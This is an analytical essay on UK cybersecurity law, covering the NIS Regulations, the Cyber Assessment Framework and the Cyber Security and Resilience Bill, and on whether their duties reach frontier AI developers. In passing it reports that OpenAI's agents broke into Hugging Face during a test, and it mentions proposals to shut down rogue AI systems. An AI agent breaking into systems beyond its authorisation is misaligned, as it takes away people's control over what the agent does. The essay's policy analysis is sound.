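# Applying cybersecurity assurance rules to frontier AI developers and to AI in critical infrastructure

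## How outcome-based cybersecurity assurance works

Cybersecurity assurance means establishing justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a computer system meets a stated security requirement. In most industries, companies do this for their own reasons or because a customer insists. But many governments legally require organisations that run services the public depends on, such as electricity, drinking water and hospitals, to keep their systems secure and to be able to show a regulator that they do.

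Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold systems whose theft or misuse could do harm well outside the companies themselves. Operators of power, water and health services can install AI in systems that the law already requires them to secure. Whether existing cybersecurity rules fit either case depends on how the rules work and on the assumptions behind them. The UK's rules are a good example to study because their guidance is public and detailed, and because Parliament has spent 2026 debating how far to widen them.

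### The duty, and who owes it

The UK rules are in *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (the NIS Regulations), which implemented a 2016 EU directive and came into force in May 2018. They place duties on operators of essential services, which are organisations that the law regulates because the public depends on what they provide. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) lists the sectors as energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Some digital providers, such as cloud services and search engines, have separate duties.

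A company usually counts as an operator if it is large enough. For drinking water, the threshold is supplying 200,000 people or more, which 17 companies in England and Wales meet, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on the Implementation of the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations* (2025). A regulator can also designate a smaller provider if an incident there would probably cause significant disruption. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill ("the Bill"), which the government introduced in November 2025, adds further kinds of company.

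Regulation 10 is the core of the regime. It requires an operator to take "appropriate and proportionate technical and organisational measures" to manage risks to the security of the network and information systems its service relies on. The operator must also take measures to prevent incidents and limit their impact, in order to keep the service running. The level of security must suit the risk, "having regard to the state of the art".

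Regulation 10 is an outcome-based duty, meaning that it legally requires regulated organisations to achieve a result but lets them choose the measures. It does not mention firewalls, password lengths or patching intervals. The required result is a level of security appropriate to the risk, so a water company that attackers break into has breached the duty only if its measures were inadequate for that risk. Because the regulation also refers to the state of the art, the standard can rise without new legislation, and measures that were adequate in 2018 may be inadequate in 2026.

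An operator is accountable for this duty to a sector regulator, which the Regulations call a competent authority. For water in England and Wales, the Drinking Water Inspectorate fills this role on behalf of ministers. It can carry out inspections, enforce the duty and demand information such as penetration test reports or risk assessments. Operators must also tell the regulator within 72 hours about any incident with a significant impact on the continuity of the service.

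That leaves a company to work out what "appropriate" means in a particular pumping station. Regulation 10 obliges operators to have regard to their regulator's guidance, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate's guidance gives a non-exhaustive list of ten suitable measures, ranging from network segmentation to vetting suppliers. More importantly, the Inspectorate requires every company to submit a yearly self-assessment against the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), a set of security outcomes published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is the UK's technical authority on cybersecurity and has no regulatory powers. The CAF does not appear in the Regulations, but according to the NCSC, nearly all UK cyber regulators now use it (Rowe, *NCSC updates Cyber Assessment Framework*).

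The framework gets its force indirectly, from a broadly worded duty, an obligation to have regard to guidance, and a regulator's choice of yardstick. This matters for AI because a regulator can change or add to the yardstick without any change to the statutory duty.

### From objectives to grades

The NCSC published the current version, *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, in August 2025. Its four objectives are divided into 14 principles, and those into 41 contributing outcomes, each a specific result that an assessor can grade.

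| Objective | Principles | Contributing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | Governance; risk management; asset management; supply chain | 9 |
| B. Protecting against cyber attack | Protection policies and processes; identity and access control; data security; system security; resilient networks and systems; staff awareness and training | 20 |
| C. Detecting cyber security events | Security monitoring; threat hunting | 7 |
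| D. Minimising the impact of incidents | Response and recovery planning; lessons learned | 5 |

In the table, for example, Objective B is protection against cyber attack. Its fourth principle, B4, is that the systems critical to the service are protected from attack. B4 has four contributing outcomes: secure design (B4.a), secure configuration (B4.b), secure management (B4.c) and vulnerability management (B4.d). Each outcome has its own table of indicators of good practice, which are short statements about the organisation that an assessor can judge true or false.

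Each column of that table corresponds to a grade, and the grading rules are deliberately asymmetric. One true statement in the "not achieved" column is normally enough to give that grade, while "achieved" normally requires every statement in its column to be true. Many outcomes also have a "partially achieved" column, where every statement must be true and, the NCSC adds, the organisation must be getting some worthwhile security benefit; doing "something vaguely relevant" does not count. Some outcomes, such as effective board direction of security (A1.a), have no middle grade.

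The NCSC describes the grading as primarily a matter of expert judgement, and one of its design requirements for the framework is to discourage tick-box assessments. An organisation may miss an indicator and still earn "achieved" if a compensating measure serves the same purpose. An assessor may also need to consider factors that the indicators don't cover.

Few organisations need the top grade on all 41 outcomes. The NCSC regards that as some way beyond basic cyber hygiene, and it leaves each regulator to set the target. The target is a profile of the grades an organisation should reach, with "achieved" for some outcomes, "partially achieved" for others, and "not applicable" for capabilities that would be excessive at that level. One way to choose a profile is to ask what sort of attacker the organisation should withstand, from one with basic skills upwards. Water companies work to two profiles,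 "sector-specific" and "enhanced"; other sectors tend to call the first "basic". In the health service, NHS Digital's *Principle B4 system security* sets "partially achieved" as the expected grade for secure design, and the NHS sets the same grade for writing security policies (B1.a).

Both the targets and the framework change over time. Some water companies' spending plans would have missed the 2028 threat resilience target, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate invited them to resubmit. According to Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government*, version 4.0 of the CAF added material on attackers' methods, secure software development and AI-related risks, and councils will move to it in September 2026 or later.

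### Grading a water company

Suppose a water company supplies 600,000 people from four treatment works. Each works depends on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In the water industry, that equipment includes chemical dosing pumps, valves and automatic shut-down systems, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025*. An assessor is grading the company on outcome B4.d, vulnerability management. To achieve this outcome, the company must manage known vulnerabilities (publicly disclosed flaws in software or hardware) so that they do not harm the service.

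The company offers this evidence:

- an inventory of every controller, workstation and software package, which staff check each week against the flaws that vendors announce;
- patching records for the systems that face the internet, where the slowest repair took nine days;
- patching records for the controllers inside the works, where engineers install patches only at two planned shutdowns a year and block the affected network connections in the meantime;
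- a file on two operator workstations whose operating system no longer gets security updates, with a diagram showing them on an isolated part of the network and a signed contract for their replacement next spring;
- the report of a yearly vulnerability test, which the company's own staff carried out.

The assessor reads the file and checks it against other evidence. She picks devices on the plant floor and looks for them in the inventory. She asks an engineer to show her a blocked connection, then compares the dates of a few patches with those of the vendors' announcements before turning to the table.

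She starts with the "not achieved" statements, since the company would receive that rating if even one were true. The inventory shows that the company understands its exposure to public vulnerabilities, the nine-day record shows that it doesn't leave externally exposed flaws open, and the yearly test shows that it has tested recently. The remaining two statements concern unsupported systems, and the workstations nearly put the company in "not achieved". It avoids that rating because it has isolated them and is actually replacing them.

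The "achieved" rating comes next. It requires four statements to be true, and two of them are not. The company should mitigate announced vulnerabilities promptly on all its systems, but a controller can go unpatched for nearly six months. It should also have a third party verify its understanding of its weaknesses, but no outsider has tested the works.

The middle column fits the company, so the assessor grades the outcome "partially achieved". One of the column's five statements closely describes the company's situation: some vulnerabilities that are not externally exposed "have temporary mitigations for an extended period". This is an odd indicator of good practice, but it seems to be a concession to places like treatment works, where engineers cannot stop the pumps whenever a vendor issues a patch.

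A different assessor might have partly agreed with the company, because "promptly" has no set time limit. The company could argue that six months with the connection blocked is prompt enough for a plant that must run continuously, or that the block is itself a compensating measure. It would still lack a third-party test, which is the easier gap to close. If the replacement contract lapsed, one statement in the "not achieved" column would become true, and the grade would drop to the lowest level regardless of the other evidence.

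A company graded "partially achieved" on B4.d has met its target if its profile sets that level, but if the profile sets "achieved", the company has to explain the shortfall and write a plan to address it. One missed outcome can also mean that a whole principle is not met. *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026) shows this in a specimen report, with invented results, from the scheme that applies the CAF to government departments. Its fictional ministry claimed all four outcomes under system security, but the reviewer accepted only three, so the principle went from "met" to "not met". The reviewer also raised the ministry's grading on risk management, where it had marked itself too low. Water companies grade themselves first too, though the Inspectorate audited every company's return in 2023 and 2024.

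### Prescriptive rules and the case for each style

The best-known alternative is the set of Critical Infrastructure Protection standards for the North American electricity grid, known as NERC CIP. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States a federal regulator makes them mandatory. A utility sorts its systems into high, medium and low impact using criteria in the standards, then applies the requirements for each class. Many of these requirements are exact. For high-impact and most medium-impact systems, CIP-007-6 requires a utility to evaluate new security patches for applicability at least once every 35 calendar days. Within 35 days of completing the evaluation, the utility must install each applicable patch, write a dated plan to mitigate the vulnerability, or revise an existing plan. Where a password alone protects a user's interactive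 access, it must have at least eight characters (or as many as the device supports), and the user must change it at least every 15 months.

If the imaginary water company were under a rule of this kind, the auditor would need three dates for each patch and very little knowledge of water treatment. If the company took 36 days to evaluate a patch, it would be in violation even if the flaw could not have hurt anyone. But if it wrote a dated plan on time for each delayed patch and carried out the plans, it would comply in full. The auditor could not object to its slow controllers, which were part of the reason it missed the top grade under the CAF.

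With prescriptive rules, everyone knows beforehand what compliance looks like. Two auditors with the same records should reach the same answer, a small utility can follow the rule without hiring an expert to interpret it, and a company with good lawyers has less room to argue its way out of a deadline. But the rules fit unusual cases badly and become outdated. The 35-day limit applies to thousands of different sites, even though attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours. Staff also have a strong incentive to focus on perfecting the paperwork, because that is what the auditor checks.

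An outcome-based duty addresses those complaints by letting the operator, which knows its own plant, decide how to achieve the outcome. The law then does not have to predict the next kind of technology or attack. But the regime depends heavily on the assessor, who has to know enough to tell a good argument from a fluent one. Companies also need to trust that another assessor would have reached the same conclusion. If the regulator cannot recruit such people, or if no one yet knows what good evidence looks like, the duty remains law but requires little in practice. For a new technology, this weakness seems more serious than those of prescriptive rules, because prescriptive rules at least fail visibly.

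Both regimes mix outcome-based and prescriptive rules. The CAF includes some numerical requirements. For example, a company must review its list of authorised users at least every six months to get the top grade on access control, and at least annually to get the middle grade. NERC handles supply-chain risk largely by requiring utilities to write and follow their own plans.

The EU and Australia sit between the two. Article 21 of the EU's NIS2 Directive, which replaced the directive behind the UK Regulations, still requires appropriate and proportionate measures, but it also lists ten areas that they must cover at a minimum. These include incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, cryptography and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. The measures must take an "all-hazards" approach, which covers floods and power cuts as well as attacks. Shelby identifies board accountability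 as the largest divergence from the UK Bill, because NIS2 makes management bodies directly responsible for cybersecurity and the Bill has no equivalent. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires those responsible for certain assets to adopt and follow a written risk management programme. The programme must identify hazards that pose a material risk to the asset and, so far as is reasonably practicable, minimise or eliminate that risk. Rules under the Act also require many of these organisations to follow a recognised cybersecurity framework from a short list, or an equivalent. All three regimes leave most of the engineering to the operator and differ mainly in how much the legislation specifies what operators must address.

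### What the regime assumes about components

Every regime described so far developed around equipment whose behaviour somebody had specified. For example, a controller at a treatment works might contain the rule "if chlorine falls below 0.5 milligrams per litre, raise the pump rate by 5 per cent". An engineer wrote that rule, and another engineer can read it, disagree with it and change it.

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Suppose the company replaces the chlorine rule with a model that takes in flow, temperature, cloudiness and recent readings and puts out a pump rate. Its engineers collect *N* past situations, each a set of readings *x* with the pump rate *y* that an experienced operator chose. The model contains adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights, compares the model's outputs with the operators'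 choices, nudges the weights in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many times. In effect it searches for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where *f* is the model's output for given readings and weights, and *L* is a penalty that grows with the gap between that output and the operator's choice. The engineers decide on the form of the model, the data and the penalty. They write ordinary code to run the search. But nobody writes the rule that links cold, cloudy water to a particular dose. If the model has such a rule, it lies spread across the weights. The large models of frontier developers come from the same basic procedure, with vast quantities of text and other data in place of pump records, several further rounds of training, and weights that can number in the hundreds of billions or more.

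The CAF relies on at least five assumptions about the components of a system. The NCSC does not present them as such, but they are fairly easy to infer from what a company is expected to show under the indicators.

- The component has a known function. A company must keep an inventory of its assets and understand normal behaviour well enough to recognise departures from it. At the top grade for monitoring, the NCSC's example is a company that fully understands which systems should communicate with each other, and when. This presupposes that somebody can say what the component is for and what would count as its going wrong.
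- Its logic is open to inspection. The outcome on software (A4.b) expects suppliers to know the composition and origin of what they deliver. It also expects testing by several methods, including static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. An expert with access and time should be able to find out why the component does what it does.
- Its configuration is stable. Secure configuration (B4.b) relies on a defined baseline, or a latest known good version, with documented changes. Evidence about the baseline then holds until somebody makes a change, and the change leaves a record.
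- The threat is an attacker from outside the component. An attacker may be a criminal, a foreign state or a disloyal employee, but the component itself is something to defend. This assumption belongs to the CAF more than to the law. The Regulations define an incident as any event with an adverse effect on the security of the systems, whatever its cause, while the profiles can take their level from the capability of the attacker.
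- Suppliers are separable. A company should know its supply chain, subcontractors included, and write into its contracts which responsibilities belong to the customer and which to the supplier (A4.a). The Bill's power to designate critical suppliers likewise depends on a regulator's being able to point to a particular company and say which service would suffer if that company's systems failed.

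## Which companies the duties reach

A company can come to owe security duties under the amended NIS Regulations in five ways. One is being designated a critical supplier under the Bill. The other four depend on the kind of service the company provides. None of the five mentions training an AI model, so whether a frontier developer owes a duty depends on what it sells, to whom and from where.

Suppose a developer with its head office in California sells access to its model to a company that runs part of Britain's electricity network. The model stays on the developer's servers. The network company's software sends it text, such as an engineer's description of a fault, and receives text back over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The network company is already an operator of essential services, so it owes the duty in regulation 10 whatever software it buys. It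 is much less clear whether the developer owes any duty.

### The five tests

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) works by amending the NIS Regulations, and its second part begins with a chapter on the persons they regulate. The routes and thresholds are roughly these:

| Route | What brings a company in | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Essential service | Providing a listed service in a listed sector, such as electricity or drinking water | Varies by sector; 300 MW of electrical load for the new category of large load controllers |
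| Data centre | Running a data centre in the UK | 1 MW of rated IT load, or 10 MW if the centre serves only its owner's business |
| Digital service | Offering cloud computing, an online search engine or an online marketplace | Small and micro businesses are exempt |
| Managed service | Managing another organisation's IT under contract, through a connection to its systems | Medium and large companies |
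| Critical supplier | Supplying a regulated organisation that depends on the supplier's systems | No size limit; a regulator designates each company individually |

The developer does not qualify as an operator of essential services, because it supplies no electricity and a regulator can designate a smaller operator only if it provides a listed service. Using a lot of power does not make the developer a large load controller either. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, gives the threshold for that category as 300 MW, which a data centre for training models can draw, but Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) describes load controllers as companies that manage electrical loads for smart appliances. If the network company took the model's advice on when to switch customers' car chargers on and off, the network company would presumably still be the controller.

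Parliament could add AI development to the list of sectors, though someone would have to define the service and set a numerical threshold. A proposal to add elections, printed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, includes a threshold of more than 50,000 registered electors. The equivalent for an AI model is not obvious, because computing power used in training, number of users and measured capability would each give a different list of companies.

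The data centre duty also doesn't apply to the developer as long as its servers are in California. If it rented space in a British data centre, the duty would fall on the company running the building, and would cover the security and continuity of the data centre service, but not what a tenant's model does. A developer that built its own large site in Britain would owe the duty for that site. Oddly, a developer's duties can therefore change with the location of its processors, even if its model and customers stay the same.

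### The API as a cloud service

The digital services route is the hardest to judge. According to the law firm SHMA, the Information Commissioner regulates digital service providers. The 2018 Regulations define a cloud computing service as one that "enables access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources".

A developer's API fits those words fairly well. Many customers share the same processors, and the developer can allocate more of them to a customer whose traffic grows. But the network company has little of the control that cloud customers usually have. It sends text and receives answers, and doesn't choose an operating system or run its own programs. The developer's lawyers could argue that the network company is buying a program's output, and that if shared servers were enough to make something a cloud service, many ordinary websites would qualify.

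Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, tabled an amendment that would add "an AI product or service" to the Bill's definition of a relevant digital service. In her explanatory statement, published in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), she describes it as probing whether the definition includes large language models and chatbots. Peers table probing amendments to make a minister explain what a clause means, and they usually withdraw them afterwards. Her amendment is decent evidence that the Bill's text doesn't settle whether these systems are covered.

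If an API is a cloud service, the developer may already owe duties under the 2018 Regulations. Being based abroad would not exempt it, since they require overseas providers to nominate a representative in the UK. If an API is not a cloud service, the developer may still have another product that is in scope. For example, a chatbot that searches the whole web to answer questions looks a good deal like a search engine.

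### Managed services and agents

The trade association techUK lists the main elements of a managed service: one organisation provides it to another under a contract, it consists of ongoing management of the customer's IT systems, and the provider (or someone it authorises) has a connection or access to those systems. The plain API lacks the second and third elements, because the developer doesn't manage the network company's IT systems and the network company connects to the developer's systems, not the other way round.

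The result could change if the developer sold an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. Such an agent might run on the developer's servers and log in to the network company's computers each night to find and install missing patches. A human contractor doing that job would be providing a managed service, and I see no reason in the three elements to treat the agent differently.

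But if the network company's own staff build the agent and call the developer's model only to decide each step, the network company holds the login and carries out the action. The developer supplies the part that makes the decisions but has no connection to the systems they affect. A court might or might not disregard this arrangement when deciding whether the duties reach the developer. Either way, the developer can influence the outcome by how it packages the product, which is an awkward property for a scope test.

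### Designation as a critical supplier

The last route can cover suppliers regardless of the category of service they provide. On 5 February 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told a Commons committee that the power is for suppliers so pivotal that a compromise or outage in their systems could cause disruption with "serious cascading impacts" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 12*, 2026). His example was Synnovis, a company that runs pathology services for hospitals. Whether the California developer meets this test depends on three conditions.

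The first is direct supply. Clause 12, in the version that reached the Lords, covers a company that supplies goods or services directly to the operator. A developer meets this condition if a network company buys from the developer's own website. It does not if the network company buys fault-diagnosis software from a British firm that calls the developer's model, because the British firm is then the direct supplier. To close this gap, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed amendment 15A, in UK Parliament's *Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee*, which would cover supply "through one or more intermediaries", provided the operator "materially depends" on it.

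Even without the amendment, the power may partly close the gap because, as DAC Beachcroft notes, it also covers suppliers to digital and managed service providers. If the network company used the model through a large cloud provider, the Information Commission (the Commissioner's successor body) could consider the developer as a supplier to that cloud provider. Each supply relationship is then direct, though a different regulator has to act.

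The second condition is that the supplier's own network and information systems matter to the supply. They matter when the developer offers its model through an API, because the service stops when the developer's servers stop. They matter much less when a cloud provider runs a copy of the model on its own machines, because the copy would still work even if the developer went offline for a month.

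Finally, an incident in those systems must be capable of causing serious disruption to the essential service and, through it, to the economy or daily life. I expect most attempts at designation to fail on this condition for now. An outage would be a nuisance if the network company used the model to summarise engineers' notes, but it could cause serious disruption if control room staff relied on the model to decide which lines to reconnect after a storm and the older procedures had lapsed. The same API contract covers both uses, so the regulator would have to find out from the operator how it uses the model.

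According to techUK, a regulator must also follow a procedure that includes consultation and an assessment before it designates a company. The Bill does not set out what a designated developer would then have to do. A UK government policy paper gives stronger defences, better management of supply chain risks and early notification of serious incidents as illustrative duties, but leaves the actual duties to secondary legislation. In the paper's example of a supplier that serves both water and energy companies from the same systems, the two sectors' regulators would coordinate.

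In British financial regulation, the Treasury can designate suppliers that many financial firms rely on as critical third parties. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the Treasury has designated five more. The financial regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial sector, and the government expects the total number of designations to stay small. If energy regulators worked the same way, a developer's designation would cover the API and the servers behind it, but could well exclude the laboratory where the developer trains its next model.

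This limits what designation can achieve. The conditions concern disruption to an operator. If thieves copied the developer's model weights, the API would keep working normally and the network company's customers would notice nothing. Yet the thieves could run the model themselves, which is one of the main harms people have in mind when they say developers need security duties.

### Two accounts of the Bill's reach

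Press reports appear to conflict on whether the duties reach AI developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (UnHerd), writes that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, "the model and its developer" could both come into scope as a critical supplier. She also says that a new government clause would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Reports citing The Register say that making a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build) does not by itself bring a company into scope.

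Clause 12 supports the second account and a narrower version of the first. Making a model is not a reason for regulation under any route, so a regulator cannot designate a developer that trains a model but sells nothing in Britain. A regulator could designate a developer once it directly supplies a British operator whose service depends on the developer's systems, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

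But Smith goes too far on open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes so that anyone can download and run them. If the network company runs one on its own computers, it's doubtful that the developer is supplying anything "directly", and after the download nothing depends on the developer's systems. Open-weight developers are probably the hardest to reach by this route. The model itself can't come into scope, because a regulator can designate only a person, such as a company.

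For developers in the rest of the world, the duties may apply in law but be hard to enforce. Hunton notes that the Bill introduces penalties based on turnover, which would worry a developer with British offices or large British customers, but a developer with neither could ignore a letter from the regulator. The regulator would then have to ask the network company, which it can inspect, why it depends on a supplier that doesn't answer.

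The clause that prompted Smith's article concerns gathering information about incidents involving AI agents. It would not make every developer a regulated provider with a standing duty to secure its systems.

### The EU's lists

The California developer would have similar arguments under the EU's NIS2 Directive. The directive's annexes list sectors and types of entity, including cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers but not model developers, so nearly the same question about the API arises. A developer that offers services in the EU as a cloud provider but has no establishment there needs a representative in the EU.

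NIS2 covers research organisations, a category missing from the UK's list. It defines them as entities whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development with a view to commercial exploitation. A frontier developer could fit that definition on a literal reading, at least in its early years. It becomes harder to argue that research is the developer's primary goal once it earns most of its money from subscriptions. I wouldn't put much weight on this route, but it is the only one in either regime that applies to developing something rather than delivering it.

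The lists also take effect through national laws, which countries have been slow to pass. The French National Assembly adopted its version at first reading on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). The French government expects the law to cover more than 18,000 companies in 18 sectors. NIS2 makes regulated companies manage supply chain security themselves, and it lacks the UK Bill's power to designate an individual supplier because an operator depends on it. The directive would therefore affect our developer mostly through its customers' contracts.

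### The Bill in Parliament

MPs debated the Bill's principles on 6 January 2026, and a committee examined it in February. Parliament carried the Bill over into a new session in May, and the Commons passed it on 16 June. The Lords debated its principles on 14 July and began detailed scrutiny in Grand Committee on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

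AI barely featured in the Bill at first. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, submitted evidence to the Commons committee in January about autonomous and adaptive systems in high-stakes settings. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who later tabled the government's amendments in the Lords, gave the government's view in written answers. On 17 February she answered a question about how effective cybersecurity law is against AI threats, saying that existing rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety already applied to AI and that the government had a voluntary code for software vendors (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March she added, in an answer also printed by Parallel Parliament, that a code of practice on AI cybersecurity was available for organisations that develop and deploy AI, and that the AI Security Institute,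 the government body that tests frontier models, was researching their risks.

These answers are the clearest statement of the case for leaving developers out. But of the four areas of law she named, only data protection includes a general duty to keep something secure, and that duty applies to personal data. A developer could comply with all four and still keep its model weights on a badly protected server. The voluntary code addresses the security of AI systems, but a regulator cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

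The most drastic proposal came from Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, in the Commons in the spring. It would have given the Secretary of State an emergency power to shut down AI systems, or the data centres hosting them, that posed a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, supported it. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have had to give as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, a data centre could have restarted only once it had taken mitigation measures and set up incident monitoring.

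Supporters could fairly say that such a procedure should be ready before an emergency. Andrea Miotti of Control AI argued that the power would help if attackers were using British data centres to launch cyber attacks, or if someone were developing a dangerous superintelligent system in the UK. But it would not reach our developer, whose servers are in California. Shutting down a whole data centre would also cut off its other tenants, which might include a hospital or the electricity network itself. A court challenge is hard to fit into an emergency measured in minutes, but removing it would give a minister an unusually blunt power.

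The government did not endorse Sobel's plan, but the Bill does let ministers direct regulated organisations in response to national security threats. Hunton's examples are closer monitoring and the separation of high-risk networks. It is debatable whether the power would also cover switching off a tenant's AI system. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. This suggests they did not think the Bill gave them enough power. Restricting access might also affect a foreign developer's sales in Britain, which a switch in a British data centre could not do.

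AI had become a major theme in the Lords. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links that attack to three amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Lord Holmes proposed 48 amendments, and the government proposed 64. Lord Holmes said the government's amendments would create a parallel regime for high-risk vendors and could force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing them. If he is right, a foreign developer could lose a British customer without being a regulated company itself.

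Mondaq's explainer also says that some in government did not want the Bill to cover too many different subjects, which is a reasonable worry about a law that has to work for reservoirs and railways. Kidron's amendment would have been the simplest way to include developers, but it seems not to have been adopted. In late October, Smith was still describing the critical supplier route as the way the Bill would cover developers.

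On 12 October the government partly shifted its position, announcing that it would explore strengthening the Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risk, as HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports. A week later it tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. Smith complained that the government had tabled the amendment at the last stage for substantive changes, leaving a single day for scrutiny.

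The Bill then returned to the Commons. Miller writes in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, that MPs debated it on a Tuesday, probably 24 November. They had passed their own version in June, so they were presumably considering the Lords' changes. On 30 November the government still planned to pass the Bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The Bill had therefore not yet received Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. Royal Assent will not settle a developer's position, because critical suppliers' duties depend on later regulations and no regulator can designate anyone until it has the power to do so.

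### Who should bear the duty

People who want developers inside the regime can point to the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a developer's own testing. No operator of essential services had bought anything, so a duty that begins with supply to an operator would not yet have applied. The developer is also the only company that can change how it trains the model, protect the weights or stop a test. Kidron's amendment needed only five words, and the existing wording of regulation 10 would suit a developer's research computers as well as it suits a treatment works.

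The phrase "an AI product or service" would cover frontier models but also the chatbot on a furniture shop's website, and exempting small businesses would still leave thousands of companies. A capability or computing threshold could fix that, with some difficulty. The regime's purpose seems to me a more serious problem. It aims to keep essential services running, as the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* confirms, so a developer could score well on continuity while its model weights were being stolen.

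New duties might also harm customers by making British operators wait longer for the models they use to find flaws in their own systems. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7 per cent of model releases were already delayed or withheld in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. The figures do not show how much of the delay comes from security rules rather than privacy law or a company's choice of where to launch first.

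The alternative that best fits the Bill's present structure is to keep the law technology-neutral and leave the duty with operators. The same model can be harmless when it drafts letters and dangerous when it controls a switch, and only the operator knows which it is doing. The operator is also in Britain, where an inspector can visit. The operator can limit what the model is connected to, keep a manual procedure in working order or buy a different product. Lord Harper took a related position in a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and supported principles that existing regulators would apply, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation.

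Operators can pass part of the duty on by contract. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* predicts that the Bill will affect companies outside its scope through customers' requirements, procurement and insurance. This works well enough when a water company is a pump manufacturer's largest customer, but badly when it is one of a frontier developer's million customers and has to accept the standard terms. The operator then has a duty covering a component it can't obtain evidence about. It can still refuse to use the component for anything important, and in many cases it should. However, duties on operators don't address harm that starts at the developer and never passes through an operator.

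Others would write a separate statute for developers. Such a law could impose duties during training and testing, before any sale, and could define an incident to include the theft of model weights. Water inspectors would not have to assess machine learning research, and Parliament could debate AI properly rather than through a late clause in a cyber bill. Lord Holmes opened the debate on 4 June by asking ministers for their assessment of the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament), although a law covering every use of AI would be a far larger undertaking than one aimed at a few developers. Some other jurisdictions already have statutes written for developers.

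The obvious objection to a new statute is the time it would take. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amended a regime that had been running for seven years, and it was still not law more than a year after its introduction. A new statute would have to start with its definitions, and would then need a regulator with staff who can judge a developer's evidence. It would also overlap with the NIS Regulations wherever a developer sells a service that counts as a cloud service.

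A separate statute for developers would not relieve the operator either. Even if the California developer kept its weights perfectly secure and passed every test a new regulator set, the network company would still have to show that its control room could cope with a wrong answer. I therefore think the case for a developers' statute is stronger if it adds to operators' duties than if it replaces them. Until there is one, designation is the most likely way for a British regulator to impose a security duty on a developer whose API falls outside the definition of cloud computing. The regulator can designate a developer only where an operator already depends on it.

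## Securing a frontier developer

If Britain's energy regulator designated the California developer as a critical supplier, it would probably use the CAF to decide what the developer's security has to achieve. But the NCSC wrote the CAF for organisations that keep essential functions running, and much of what a frontier developer has to protect is valuable because nobody else has it.

### What there is to protect

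Model weights come first on most lists of what a frontier developer should protect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that training a model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise, and the weights are the result. It reports estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now well out of date. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. The thief also avoids the developer's monitoring and usage limits.

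A developer has other things to protect as well:

- Training data and code. Much of the data comes from public websites, so keeping it unaltered matters more than keeping it secret.
- The training pipeline, meaning the machines and software that turn data into weights. Anyone who can alter the pipeline can alter every model that comes out of it.
- Research knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make models better, some of which a visitor could pick up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.
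- Models in internal use, including unreleased ones. These may write the developer's code and run its experiments, so a thief would want them and they also have access to much of what he would want next.

The last item will probably become more important. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that once models can automate AI research, more of their economic value will come from work inside the company than from serving customers. A developer could then keep its most valuable model in-house for months before selling access to it.

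### The CAF's objectives inside a developer

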